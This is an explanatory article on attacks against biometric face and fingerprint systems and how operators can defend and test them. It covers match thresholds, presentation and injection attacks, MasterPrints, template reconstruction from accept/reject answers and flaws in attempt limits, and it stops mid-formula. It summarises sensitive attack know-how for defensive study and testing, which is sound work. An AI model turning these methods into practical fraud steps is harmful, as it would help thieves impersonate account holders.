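# Adversarial attacks and defences in biometric payment, access control and self-service systems

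## How biometric checks decide, and where they can be attacked

A biometric system recognises people automatically by physical or behavioural traits, such as their face, fingerprint, iris, voice, palm or way of typing. Phones use biometrics to unlock and to approve payments, shops to charge customers, offices to open doors, border authorities to check travellers, and banks to confirm that whoever is moving money owns the account. These systems all work in much the same way. A sensor takes a measurement, software reduces it to a list of numbers, and a computer compares that list with one it stored earlier. Two measurements of the same person never agree exactly, because light, pose and skin all change, so the system accepts any measurement that is similar enough to the stored one instead of requiring an exact match, as it would with a password.

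### From camera to decision

In a face check, the camera captures a picture or a short video. In the first step, detection, software finds the face and draws a box around it. In the next, alignment, it locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, then turns and scales the picture until they sit in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential recognition network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, eliminating about two thirds of its errors.

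Two checks can then end the attempt before any identity matching. A quality check rejects images that are too dark, too blurred or too far off-angle. Presentation attack detection (PAD), which vendors often call liveness detection, is meant to distinguish a live person from a photograph, a screen or a mask. Products arrange these steps differently. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline with PAD first, quality second and matching last, and counts an attack as a success only if it gets through all three.

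The recognition model, a neural network, computes the template (also called an embedding): a list of numbers, usually several hundred of them, that stands for the face. Training pushes the network to give two pictures of one person lists that point in nearly the same direction, and pictures of different people lists that point apart. A common way to score the agreement, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, also use to measure how well attacks work, is cosine similarity:

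similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a is the enrolled template and b is the new one. a · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score runs from −1 to 1, and the system accepts the person if the score reaches a fixed threshold.

Suppose templates had only three numbers and a user enrolled with (2, 1, 2), whose length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. A new picture of the same user gives (2, 2, 1), also of length 3. The products add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so the score is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89. A stranger's face gives (2, −2, 1), and the score is 4/9, or 0.44. With a threshold of 0.60, the user gets in and the stranger does not. If the stranger puts on printed glasses that shift the template to (2, −1, 2), the products add up to 7, the score rises to 0.78, and the stranger gets in. A threshold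 of 0.80 would have stopped this attempt and still admitted the user, but a threshold of 0.90 would have rejected both.

### One person or everyone, and two kinds of error

In verification (1:1), the system compares a person with one claimed identity, such as the owner of a phone or the holder of a passport. In identification (1:N), it searches everyone enrolled for the best match. With identification, the user doesn't have to present a card or type a name, but a stranger has as many chances of an accidental match as there are people in the database.

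Both forms make the same two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of attempts by impostors using no tricks that the system accepts. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of attempts by the rightful user that it rejects. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. The US standards agency, NIST, counts single comparisons rather than whole attempts, and calls the corresponding measures the false match rate and the false non-match rate. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover people logging in to government services online, require a false match rate no higher than 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%.

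The FAR measures resistance to "zero-effort" attackers, as Adler (2007) explained in *Biometrics system security*, so a low FAR does not show that a system is secure against fraud. NIST specifies its 1 in 10,000 for zero-effort attackers, and Apple's figure for Face ID also describes people who make no effort to deceive the system. According to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*, the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone with Face ID is below 1 in 1 million. The chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13, even if they are not trying to deceive the system.

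The spoof acceptance rate (SAR) measures how well a system resists deliberate attacks. It is the share of presentation attacks that the whole system, detector and matcher together, accepts as the victim. NIST, which uses a different name for this measure, recommends that testing show a rate below 7%. That limit is 700 times the false match rate that the same document allows, which gives some idea of how different stopping deliberate attacks is from preventing chance matches.

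### Where an attacker can act

International standards bodies identify nine points of attack on a generic biometric system. Someone securing an installation can group them into five places: the input to the sensor, the data after capture, the model, the stored template and the enrolment record.

At the sensor, the attacker presents something false to a working device. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) defines a presentation attack by its goal of interfering with the system's operation, so the definition covers altered fingerprints and dead fingers as well as artificial objects. Presentation attack detection (PAD) relies on evidence at the sensor and, as ISO/IEC acknowledge, cannot infer what the person intends. The standard covers only attacks at the sensor, so a product that has passed a test under it may still be vulnerable at other points.

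An injection attack bypasses the sensor by replacing the captured data with false data before the model computes a template. For example, an attacker might feed a banking app a prepared video in place of the phone's camera feed. Even a perfect mask detector does little against this attack, because the video doesn't come from the camera. The ISO/IEC working draft *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) treats injection as a separate type of attack that needs its own tests, and links its rise to remote identity checks, where untrusted people use their own cameras.

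The model can fail without a break-in, because some inputs make it err. An attacker with access to its training data can also plant examples that teach it a wrong association, which Kilany and Mahfouz call poisoning. An attacker who steals the model can practise attacks on the copy in private.

An attacker who can overwrite a stored template can substitute their own face for the victim's, and one who can read it may be able to reconstruct a usable biometric, a route that Adler lists as template regeneration. NIST notes that schemes for revoking a biometric like a password exist but are not widely available. Many systems also change their templates in normal use. According to Apple's platform security guide (2026), Face ID can add a new capture to the enrolled data when a failed match was close and the user enters the correct passcode just afterwards. This helps the system recognise users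 whose appearance changes with beards or make-up, but it also makes the template partly dependent on who knows the passcode.

The enrolment record links a template to a name, an account or a passport. If that link is false, every later check can work correctly and still admit the wrong person. An impostor may enrol using someone else's documents, or two people may share one document using a morph, a blended portrait that matches both their faces. The ISO/IEC standard on presentation attacks excludes morphs, so a presentation attack detection (PAD) certificate does not show whether a system can detect them.

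### Fakes, adversarial examples and deepfakes

People often use these words as if they meant the same thing. They differ in what does the deceiving.

An ordinary fake is a copy of the victim, such as a printed photograph, a replayed video or a silicone mask. It matches because it resembles the victim, and a person looking at it would also recognise the victim. Only presentation attack detection (PAD) can stop it. Cao and colleagues found the matching stage "extremely vulnerable" once a printed portrait had passed PAD with a good quality score, as expected, since the portrait shows the right face.

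An adversarial example is an input computed to make a model err, and it need not resemble the victim. A guard may see the attacker's own face behind odd glasses while the model computes a template close to the victim's. Researchers call a change confined to one region, such as a sticker or a glasses frame, an adversarial patch. Wang and colleagues separate physical attacks, which alter the scene before the camera captures it, from digital attacks, which alter pixels afterwards. Digital changes can be too faint for the eye to notice, but to use them against an installed system, an attacker first needs a way to inject data.

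A deepfake is a face that a generative model has made or altered to look like a real person to both people and machines. The term describes how the image was made, not how it reaches the system. A deepfake is a presentation attack if the attacker plays it on a tablet in front of the camera, and an injection attack if the attacker feeds it in behind the camera. ISO/IEC give the second case as their example of injection, which may be why "deepfake" and "injection attack" are confused.

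Real attacks combine ordinary fakes with adversarial methods. Cao and colleagues searched for colours of light that made the PAD model err, then lit printed portraits with them. This adversarial lighting targeted the PAD model, not the matcher. More than 96% of attempts fooled the PAD model, and 88% got through the whole pipeline. Access control operators need the second figure, which papers that attack a single model do not report.

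### What the attacker wants and knows

In an impersonation attack, the attacker tries to pass as a chosen person by raising the similarity to that person's template above the threshold. In a dodging attack, the attacker tries to avoid being recognised by lowering the similarity to their own template below the threshold. Dodging is usually easier because the attacker can move away from their own template in any direction.

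Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know the model fully, including its internal parameters, and can calculate which changes move the score. In a black-box attack, they have at most the model's answers to queries, so they often work on a model of their own and rely on transferability, the degree to which an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that white-box access is realistic, because companies rarely publish their parameters. This objection is reasonable for a payment provider's server, but less convincing for a door reader that contains the model and hangs on an outside wall, or for any product built on a published network.

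### Writing down the threat for five deployments

A useful threat statement specifies, in a sentence or two, who is attacking and for what gain, where they attack, what they know and possess, who is watching, and how many tries they get. It should also list what it leaves out. *A Mobile Payment Scheme Using Biometric Identification with Mutual Authentication*, by Sturgess and Martinovic, sets a good example for face payment. It lists six attacks, including a presentation attack on a particular victim whose PIN the attacker has seen, and another on any victim. It excludes attacks on enrolment, liveness detection and the server. The liveness exclusion matters because the paper's conclusion that a copied face will fail rests partly on an assumption that the liveness check works.

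**Phone unlock and payment.** Nobody supervises the check, but an attacker must first get hold of the phone. Matching runs on the device. Apple's system confirms that the user's eyes are open and directed at the phone, projects thousands of infrared dots to build a depth map, and sends signed data to an isolated processor, the Secure Enclave, which does the comparison. A separate neural network checks for photographs and masks. After five failures, the phone requires the passcode. To pay in a shop, the user must also double-click a side button, which is wired to the Secure Enclave so that malicious software cannot easily forge the gesture. Under the Android Open Source Project's rules for phones, a biometric pipeline is secure only if an attacker who has taken over the operating system's core still cannot read raw biometric data or inject false data to influence the decision. A successful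 attack gives access to one person's data and cards, and the attacker has to steal another phone to repeat it.

**Face payment at a till** is usually identification, and the customer may carry nothing. Toss, a South Korean finance app, runs one of the larger services, with 9 million sign-ups by October 2026 according to Biometric Update's *Toss takes face payments to self-service kiosks*. Users enrol in the app with an official identity document, as Kurier's *Mit dem Handy zahlen?* (2026) reports. According to Bizhankook's *Payment via the person behind me?*, the terminal takes the largest face in view as the payer's, holds the payment if it detects several faces, and asks for further authentication when the match is uncertain. The article looked into rumours of bystanders being charged and found that Toss had recorded no such complaints.

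It is less clear where the matching runs. Biometric Update's *Toss gets lift from biometric retail payments, plans 2026 US IPO* (2026) places it in the shop terminal, while Toss describes face data on a separate server. A merchant should ask where it runs, because that determines which machine and which cable need protection. Limits on tries are also harder to apply than on a phone. A failed 1:N search has no claimed account to count the failure against, so the operator has to count failures by terminal or by time. The attacker also may not care whose account is billed. Sturgess and Martinovic point out that an unregistered person could match a random user, who would then be billed, and they add a PIN to catch this. Toss promises to reimburse fraudulent payments, which moves the loss from the customer to the company but doesn't make the fraud harder.

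**An office door reader.** Most access control systems work unattended, as Cao and colleagues observe, so an attacker at a side door at night does not need to look natural. This makes the imperceptible changes emphasised in much of the academic literature less relevant. In a survey by the same researchers, people in the industry rated conspicuous but cheap attacks as the greater threat to commercial systems. Matching may run in the reader or on a server for the whole building, and the owner usually chooses how many failures trigger a lockout or an alarm. What an attacker gains depends on the door, so the same product can face very different threats at a gym and at a server room.

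European Union law lets member states use self-service kiosks and automated gates for travellers from outside the bloc only if someone supervises their use and border guards can see the results, according to EUR-Lex's *The European Union's Entry/Exit System*. EuroAirport's *How does automation ease border crossings for non-EU nationals?* explains that travellers at the Franco-Swiss airport register at a kiosk, then walk to an officer who already has the outcome and can ask questions. Part of the check relies on central records. An attacker who fails has to talk to a trained official, which deters repeated attempts better than a limit on failed attempts does. A hotel check-in kiosk may use similar cameras with nobody nearby, so a vendor's airport references are weak evidence of how it will perform in an unstaffed lobby. An attacker has less to gain there, though a room key can give them access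 to a guest and the guest's belongings.

A banking app can check a customer's face in two ways that look alike on the screen. If it uses Face ID, matching runs on the phone and the app receives only the result. If it runs its own selfie check, it sends pictures to a server, and an attacker may control the phone, the camera and the software between them. NIST prefers local matching because central servers can be attacked on a larger scale. For central matching, NIST requires the server to authenticate the sensor or device before capture. Báo Nghệ An reports a similar rule from Vietnam's central bank, which requires banking apps to shut down on devices that show signs of tampering or emulation.

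A successful attacker gains whatever the check protects. Vietnam has required biometric authentication for transfers above 10 million dong (roughly US$390) since July 2024, according to the State Bank of Vietnam's *Adding one more protective shield to better protect customers using banking services* (2024). Bangkok Bank used to require a face scan for transfers above 50,000 baht each or 200,000 baht a day, and now lets customers choose their own limit. NIST's rule for online login is a reasonable starting point for limiting attempts. It allows five consecutive failures, or ten if presentation attack detection (PAD) meets NIST's requirements, and then imposes a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt.

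| Deployment | Who watches | Where matching runs | Tries | First threat to write down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | No one | On the phone | Five on an iPhone, then passcode | A thief holding the phone shows it a likeness of the owner |
| Till | A cashier, or no one at a kiosk | Terminal or server | Operator decides; hard to count per person | An impostor matches any enrolled customer |
| Office door | Usually no one | Reader or building server | Owner decides | An outsider returns at night with a likeness of an employee |
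| Airport or hotel kiosk | Border officer; in a hotel, perhaps no one | Partly against central records at a border | A border officer can step in; a hotel must set a limit | A traveller uses another person's document |
| Banking selfie | No one | Bank or state server | Bank decides | A fraudster injects false video of a customer |

### Why watchlists fear the opposite attack

Impersonation is the first threat in all five rows because a payment system or a door refuses by default when nothing matches. Someone who dodges recognition is refused, so an attacker gains only from a false acceptance. These systems can therefore use a strict threshold and give honest users a second attempt.

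ISO/IEC distinguish systems that recognise friends from systems that recognise foes. A watchlist system looks for foes, such as banned gamblers, known shoplifters or wanted persons, and anyone who doesn't match can walk on. The useful attack is therefore dodging, or avoiding a match. It requires no knowledge of any victim and may leave no trace, because a successful dodge looks like an ordinary passer-by in the log. Impersonating someone on the list would only get the attacker flagged, or an innocent person if the aim is harassment.

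Some installations contain both kinds of check. Before issuing a driving licence, an authority may search its existing photographs to stop one person from collecting several identities. It is then using its own customers as a watchlist, and a dishonest applicant wants to avoid matching their earlier record. The border kiosk must confirm that the traveller is the passport holder, to prevent impersonation, but it must also find any earlier entry in the system, which a traveller who has overstayed wants to avoid matching.

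## Setting match thresholds and attempt limits

A higher match threshold keeps out more impostors but also refuses more genuine users, so a tester choosing one needs scores from pairs of photographs of different people and from pairs of the same person. NIST measures the false match rate by running the software on many pairs of photographs of different people, then dividing the number of scores at or above the threshold by the number of pairs. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below the threshold. If the two sets of scores overlap, no threshold brings both rates to zero.

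The same match threshold can produce different error rates on different models. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2025), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, give cosine similarity thresholds for two widely used face networks. ArcFace wrongly matched 1% of different-person pairs at a threshold of about 0.28, and 0.1% at about 0.41. FaceNet reached the same rates at about 0.38 and 0.52. An operator who copies a threshold from one product to another, or keeps the old one after the vendor updates the model, may therefore get a very different error rate.

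### How retries add up

The chance that a single try by an impostor fails is 1 − FAR. If tries are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − FAR)^k, so the chance of at least one false acceptance is:

P = 1 − (1 − FAR)^k

Android requires a FAR of 1 in 50,000, or 0.00002. With five tries, an impostor's chance of being accepted is 1 − 0.99998^5, which is about 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. When the result is this small, multiplying the FAR by the number of tries gives almost the same answer, so 50 tries would give an impostor about 1 chance in 1,000. Multiplying overstates the chance when the number of tries is large. For 50,000 tries it gives 100%, but the actual chance is 63%.

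Repeated tries by the same person are not independent. A stranger whose finger scores badly once will probably score badly again, so the average stranger's chance of being accepted within five tries is somewhat lower than the formula gives. The few strangers whose fingers resemble the owner's have a much better chance on every try.

Retries help honest users more than impostors. With Android's FRR figure of 10%, a second try would cut the share of users refused to 1% if it were independent of the first, while only doubling an impostor's chance to 1 in 25,000. The real gain is smaller, because a wet finger may spoil both tries, but a few retries are still worth allowing. After five failures, the cause is probably something another try won't fix.

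The formula also shows how much testing a low FAR requires. If the true rate were 1 in 50,000, a test of about 150,000 independent attempts would still have a 5% chance of producing no false acceptances. A few thousand attempts are therefore weak evidence for a claimed rate of 1 in 50,000, even if none of them produced a false acceptance.

### Searching everyone enrolled

The same formula works for identification, with the number of people enrolled in place of the number of tries. At a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, a search of 10,000 enrolled customers wrongly matches a stranger with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. The probability rises to 9.5% with 100,000 customers and 63% with a million.

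If a service the size of Toss, with 9 million sign-ups, searched all of its customers at a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, nearly every stranger who looked at a terminal would match someone. To reduce that to 1% of strangers, it would need a rate of about one in 900 million.

The cheaper solution is to compare each face with fewer customers. Alipay's face-payment kiosk at a KFC in Hangzhou, which opened in 2017, asked customers for a phone number as well as a face scan. A full number leaves one account to check, which turns identification into verification. Even the last four digits would divide 9 million customers into 10,000 groups of about 900. At a false match rate of one in a million, a stranger would then match someone in the group about once in 1,100 searches. Phone numbers are not secret, so they prevent accidental charges much better than they stop an attacker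 who has chosen a victim and knows the number. An attacker who doesn't care whom he charges can also enter different digits on each attempt to search a new group.

An operator can calculate the false match rate it needs from the risk it will accept. Suppose an office with 500 employees wants a stranger to have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being let in over three tries. The reader compares each try with all 500 employees, making up to 1,500 comparisons, so it needs a false match rate of about 1 in 15 million. If employees tap a card first, the reader compares each try only with the cardholder's record, so it makes at most three comparisons and a rate of 1 in 30,000 is enough.

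### Impostors who resemble the victim

These calculations all assume an impostor picked at random, so they are little help in estimating the risk from a deliberate attacker. Android's rules, for example, set the same FAR of 1 in 50,000 for all three security classes, although a device in the weakest class may accept up to 30% of fakes.

Even without a fake, an attacker can be accepted more often than the FAR by choosing, from several stolen identity documents, the one whose photograph looks most like him. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) measured a mild version of this in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, held at the Maryland Test Facility. Sixteen commercial systems compared selfies with the photographs on US state identity documents. According to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, 1,632 volunteers took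 part using three phone models.

According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher for demographically similar impostors, and only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable rates against them. "Demographically similar" means of similar age, sex and race, according to *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, an announcement by Paravision, one of the companies tested. It adds that only three systems met the DHS goal of a false match rate below 0.01% for such pairs.

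This part of the rally compared real pictures of different people and involved no spoofs, despite the headline in Biometric Update. It paired the pictures by broad category rather than by how alike the people looked, so an attacker who picks a lookalike by eye might well succeed at more than 11 times the ordinary rate.

Suppose a system has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and a fraudster has 1,000 stolen documents. If the documents belong to random people, the chance that at least one matches his face is about 10%. If they all belong to people of his own age, sex and race, and this raises the false match rate by a factor of 11, as it did for the median system in the rally, the chance is about 67%.

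This happens because face networks rely partly on features shared by people of the same gender and race. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, tested five commercial face algorithms on 333 volunteers. All five gave higher similarity scores to pairs of different people who shared a gender and race, but an iris algorithm did not. Patterns linked to gender and race accounted for an average of 10% of the variation in the face scores. Removing these patterns reduced the effect but also made it harder to tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs, so vendors can't remove them without losing accuracy.

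This affects searches too. Howard and colleagues point out that a small rise in the false match rate can matter a great deal when a system searches a large database, and that a man is more likely to be misidentified against a mostly male wanted list. The independence assumed in the 1% calculation therefore fails, and strangers who resemble many of the enrolled customers face a higher-than-average risk of a false match.

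A single threshold also gives different demographic groups different levels of security. In 2019 NIST found that false positive rates often varied by factors of 10 to more than 100 across groups, while false negative rates often varied by factors below 3. A buyer should ask for the false match rate in each group and for pairs within the same group, since an overall average can hide high rates in either. Even then, twins and siblings remain hard to tell apart. Grother, a face recognition researcher at NIST, puts the share of Americans who have an identical twin at 0.7%.

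### Fingerprints and faces that match many people

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim can still do better than a random impostor by presenting a biometric that matches unusually many people. Phones with small fingerprint sensors are a natural target. Each reading covers only part of a finger, so the phone stores several partial prints at enrolment and accepts a new reading that matches any of them. In *MasterPrint*, Roy, Memon and Ross investigated this weakness. *A Novel Approach for Partial Fingerprint Identification to Mitigate MasterPrint Generation* (2019) defines a MasterPrint as a partial print that matches more than 4% of the users in a database.

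Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017) quotes the original research, in which one MasterPrint matched 1.4% of the stored partial prints but 10.6% of the people at a false match rate of 0.1%. The second figure is higher because the database held 12 partial prints of each person. If the 12 comparisons had been independent, the formula for retries would have given about 16%. The increase is still large enough that a vendor's error rate means little unless the vendor says whether it applies to one stored print or to a whole attempt.

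The early synthetic MasterPrints were lists of ridge endings and forks. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) produced complete images instead. They trained a neural network to generate realistic partial fingerprints, then used an evolutionary search to find images that a commercial matcher accepted for as many people as possible. They tested the results on people whose prints were not used in the search.

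*Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (Charity, Memon and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to sets of ten prints, since most systems allow more than one try. Each new print in a set had to match people the earlier ones missed. The table shows the percentage of people matched at each false match rate. The first three rows come from Bontrager and colleagues, and the last two from Charity and colleagues, who used a newer version of the matcher.

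| Prints presented | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MasterPrint | 1.88 | 6.60 | 33.40 |
| Five MasterPrints | 6.88 | 30.69 | 77.92 |
| One DeepMasterPrint | 1.11 | 22.50 | 76.67 |
| Ten random synthetic prints | 0.14 | 6.75 | 53.77 |
| Ten prints chosen to match different people | 2.38 | 40.86 | 96.69 |

Ten random prints, chosen with no search, matched more than half of the people at the 1% setting, so much of the danger there comes from making many comparisons at a loose threshold. The optimised prints did far better than random ones at the stricter settings, but all the match rates in the table fall sharply as the threshold tightens.

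Bontrager and colleagues considered 0.01% an unlikely setting, because it would inconvenience genuine users. Android's 1 in 50,000 is 0.002%, five times stricter, and it applies to a whole attempt, which may include many comparisons. Neither team tested a setting that strict. The prints also matched far fewer people on other matchers. At 0.1%, the DeepMasterPrint made from phone-style sensor images matched 22.5% of people on the matcher used to create it, but 2.78% and 3.61% on two others. Both teams used digital images and made no physical fingers from them, so the percentages are not success rates against phones.

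Shmelkin, Wolf and Friedlander (2021) applied the same idea to faces in *Generating master faces for dictionary attacks with a network-assisted latent space evolution*, and found that fewer than ten synthetic faces could match over 40% of the people in a public photograph collection. Terhörst and colleagues later tested master faces on six newer recognition networks, and found that faces made on one network did about as well as ordinary impostors on another. Master faces are therefore a concern mainly where an attacker can obtain the target's model. Android's face tests don't cover such patterns. Its guidance says that nobody has yet shown them to work against systems that measure depth, but that future research plausibly could.

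### What yes-or-no answers reveal

Every answer from a matcher reveals a little about the stored template. If the system returns a similarity score, an attacker can see whether each change brings the input closer. Many newer designs encrypt the template and return only "accepted" or "refused". Rahimi and colleagues showed that these measures are not enough if the attacker can query the matcher often.

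Their argument is geometric. In a system that measures distance, the accepted inputs fill a sphere with the victim's template at its centre. A series of yes-or-no answers can locate a point on the surface, where "accepted" turns into "refused". Enough points on the surface determine the centre, just as three points on a circle determine its centre on paper. The expected number of queries is:

queries = 1/FMR + P × (d + 1)

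The first term is the average number of queries needed to find an accepted input at a given false match rate (FMR). P is the number of queries used to locate each surface point, and d is the length of the template. With 20 queries per point and a template of 512 numbers, the second term is 20 × 513, or 10,260. The total is 10,360 queries at an FMR of 1%, and 11,260 at 0.1%.

The researchers then generated faces from the recovered templates. At least 99% passed when the same recognition network compared them with the same enrolled photograph. When a different network compared them with a different photograph of the victim, 34% to 80% passed, depending on the networks and thresholds. A leak from one service could therefore help an attacker against another, and the victim can't change their face afterwards.

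In a second paper, *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026), Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman cut the number of queries to about 2,000 by adding a model of what human faces look like, which rules out most templates that would otherwise fit the answers. When the system returned scores, about 50 queries were enough. Operators can respond immediately by removing scores from error messages, replies to apps, and logs that outsiders can read.

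Both papers assume the attacker can send lists of numbers straight to the matcher and can use the same feature-extraction model. Someone holding pictures up to a door reader can do neither precisely enough. The attack is more relevant to a matching server that accepts templates from phones or terminals an attacker may control. The thresholds in both papers were also fairly loose. At NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000, an attacker without a picture of the victim would need 10,000 tries on average just to find the first accepted input.

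### What attempt limits can stop

A firm limit of five or ten tries per account makes a 2,000-query attack impossible, but a delay between tries only slows it. At one try every 30 seconds, 2,000 queries take less than 17 hours and 11,260 take about four days, which is practical for an automated attack on a valuable target.

The choice of which attempts to count matters as much as the limit. Many rules count consecutive failures and reset the count after a success. This works against guessing, but in template reconstruction many queries succeed, and each success resets the count. A matching server should therefore also limit the total number of queries per account, including accepted ones, and raise an alarm when many inputs score close to the threshold. Rahimi and colleagues suggest limiting queries, detecting searches near the threshold and adding some randomness to the decision, though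 they did not test these defences.

Limits per account also fail to stop attacks spread over many accounts. At a FAR of 1 in 10,000, an attacker who makes five tries on each of 10,000 accounts can expect about five successes without exceeding the limit on any of them. Online services therefore need separate limits for each device and network address. With strict lockouts, anyone who can start a login can lock out the rightful user by failing on purpose, so it is usually better to disable only the biometric and let the user continue with a passcode.

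A limit also has to work as designed. In *BrutePrint* (2023), Yu Chen and Yiling He reported that flaws in how phones handled failed fingerprint attempts could defeat the limit. Of the ten models they tested, the Android and Huawei phones allowed unlimited attempts, while the iPhones allowed only a few extra. The attack required physical access to the phone's internal electronics, so it threatened stolen phones rather than those still in their owners' possession.

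The 1 in 10,000 chance of a false acceptance was calculated for five tries, and with unlimited tries one will eventually occur. Chen and He recommended changing how phones count cancelled attempts and encrypting the data sent between the fingerprint sensor and the processor. Manufacturers can correct the counting in software, but encrypting the link may require different hardware. The 2023 results don't show which models have since received either fix, so a company that lets staff approve payments on older phones should check each model with its manufacturer.

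## Testing against photographs, screens and masks

Attempt limits stop attackers who need thousands of tries, but someone with a good photograph or mask of the owner may need only one. The matcher will accept a faithful copy, so security then depends on presentation attack detection (PAD). A buyer therefore needs to know what evidence a product's detector relies on and which fakes the testers used.

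### How detectors tell a face from a fake

Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, divide PAD methods into passive and active. A passive method analyses a picture or video the camera has already taken. An active method requires the user to do something in real time, such as blink or move their head.

Many passive detectors rely on texture. Printers produce dots, screens have a pixel grid that can cause faint wavy patterns on camera, and both tend to distort colour and glare. A neural network trained on pictures of real people and fakes learns to tell them apart by these traces. The method needs only an ordinary camera and a single picture, so it is cheap to add. It fails when the traces are too faint, such as when a poor camera views a sharp print, and it can fail on materials missing from the training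 pictures.

Motion analysis compares several frames. When a live person turns slightly, the nose shifts more than the ears because it is closer to the camera, whereas all parts of a flat photograph shift together. Blinking is also a sign of life. These checks catch a still photograph, but a replayed video contains real blinks, and a person wearing a mask really moves. Cheap deepfake tools can now make a single photograph blink, smile and speak. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login products, puts such videos in the easiest of three classes of attack in its test rules, *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

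Challenge-response tests make it harder to fool a system with a recording. According to *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), online identity checks usually ask customers to perform facial actions, or change the colour of the screen to change the light on the face. If the app picks the order at random, a video recorded earlier will show the wrong movement or colour. Someone in a mask or a deepfake that responds live can still turn their head when asked. The extra steps take time and confuse some honest users.

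Infrared systems light the face with wavelengths that people cannot see, so they also work in the dark. Most phone and tablet screens emit little light in this range, so a face displayed on one hardly appears to an infrared camera. Printed photographs are less predictable, and the FIDO Alliance warns that their infrared reflectance can depend on the make and model of the printer. A mask can still pass if its material reflects infrared much as skin does.

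Depth sensing catches flat fakes of every kind. A projector casts a known pattern of infrared dots, and a camera a short distance to one side records where each dot lands. The closer the surface, the further the dot shifts:

distance = (focal length × gap between projector and camera) / shift

If the projector and camera are 25 mm apart and the focal length is equivalent to 600 pixels, a dot on a cheek 300 mm away shifts by 600 × 25/300, or 50 pixels. A dot on the tip of the nose, 30 mm closer, shifts by about 56. On a photograph held flat at 300 mm, both dots shift by 50, so software can tell that the face has no depth. A three-dimensional mask produces a plausible depth map, so Apple adds a separate network to detect masks.

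Whatever evidence the detector uses, it usually reduces it to a score and compares that score with a threshold. The APCER is the share of fakes it accepts as real, and the BPCER is the share of real people it rejects as fake. As with the FAR and FRR, lowering one raises the other, so a vendor who quotes only one gives an incomplete result.

### Choosing fakes by cost and skill

The main international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines the measures and what a laboratory must report. It doesn't set a pass mark or a fixed list of fakes, so a buyer learns little from the claim "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" without seeing the vendor's report. The standard groups fakes made by the same method into a "species" and requires results for each species, because an attacker will use whichever works best.

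The FIDO Alliance sorts types of spoof, such as printed photographs and masks, into levels by the time, skill and equipment they require, and by how hard it is to obtain the victim's likeness.

| Level | Time and skill | Examples for faces | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day, no expertise | Printed photograph, photograph on a screen, video animated from one photograph | A picture from social media |
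| B | Up to a week, some proficiency | Video on a screen, paper mask | A video or high-quality photograph |
| C | More than a week, expertise | Silicone or ceramic mask, 3D-printed face, advanced deepfake on a screen | A high-quality photograph or 3D data |

FIDO's accredited laboratories test six species from Level A, eight from Level B and none from Level C, so a FIDO certificate is not evidence that a product can detect a silicone mask. The total of 14 can overstate the variety, since FIDO counts the same photograph printed on two models of printer as two species. At least four of the Level B species must suit the product's technology, which limits how many screens a laboratory can use to test an infrared camera that can barely detect them.

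The fakes used in a test have to be good enough to fool the matcher. A blurred printed photo makes any detector look effective, because the matcher would have rejected it anyway. FIDO requires laboratories to check each fake first, for example by showing that it matches the victim on another system without presentation attack detection (PAD).

How testers obtain the likeness also matters, especially for fingerprints, because a mould pressed from a willing volunteer's finger is a much better copy than a thief is likely to get. Android requires tests with prints lifted from a surface and permits, but does not require, tests with moulds from volunteers, while FIDO excludes such moulds.

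### Calibrating the fake and running the attempts

A fake that fails head-on may succeed at a slight angle, where glare disappears or the picture fills the frame differently. Android's protocol therefore has a calibration phase. After enrolling a volunteer's real face, the tester holds the fake 20 to 80 cm from the phone and moves it in steps of ten degrees, up, down and to each side, recording where the phone unlocks. The test then uses the position where the fake unlocks the phone most reliably. The tester repeats this for each species and tries a variety of faces, since a detector may work less well for some groups of people.

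Testing each fake at its best angle measures the system at its weakest point. An attacker can buy the same model and practise at home, and FIDO assumes in its rules that he will, so the test is reasonable even if it may seem unfair to the manufacturer. However, FIDO asks testers to let their presentations vary naturally over ten tries with each fake, which probably gives a lower success rate than ten tries at the best angle.

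Android then requires at least ten enrolled people and at least ten attempts against each. Testers should use the actual device, or at least its sensor. Android's example is a voice-unlock model tuned in an echo-free room with several microphones, which behaves very differently on a phone with one microphone in a noisy place. The same applies to a face detector tested on a developer's camera and installed behind the tinted glass of a door reader.

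### Counting successes

Android calculates the spoof acceptance rate (SAR) as follows:

SAR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_E) / (U × E) × 100%

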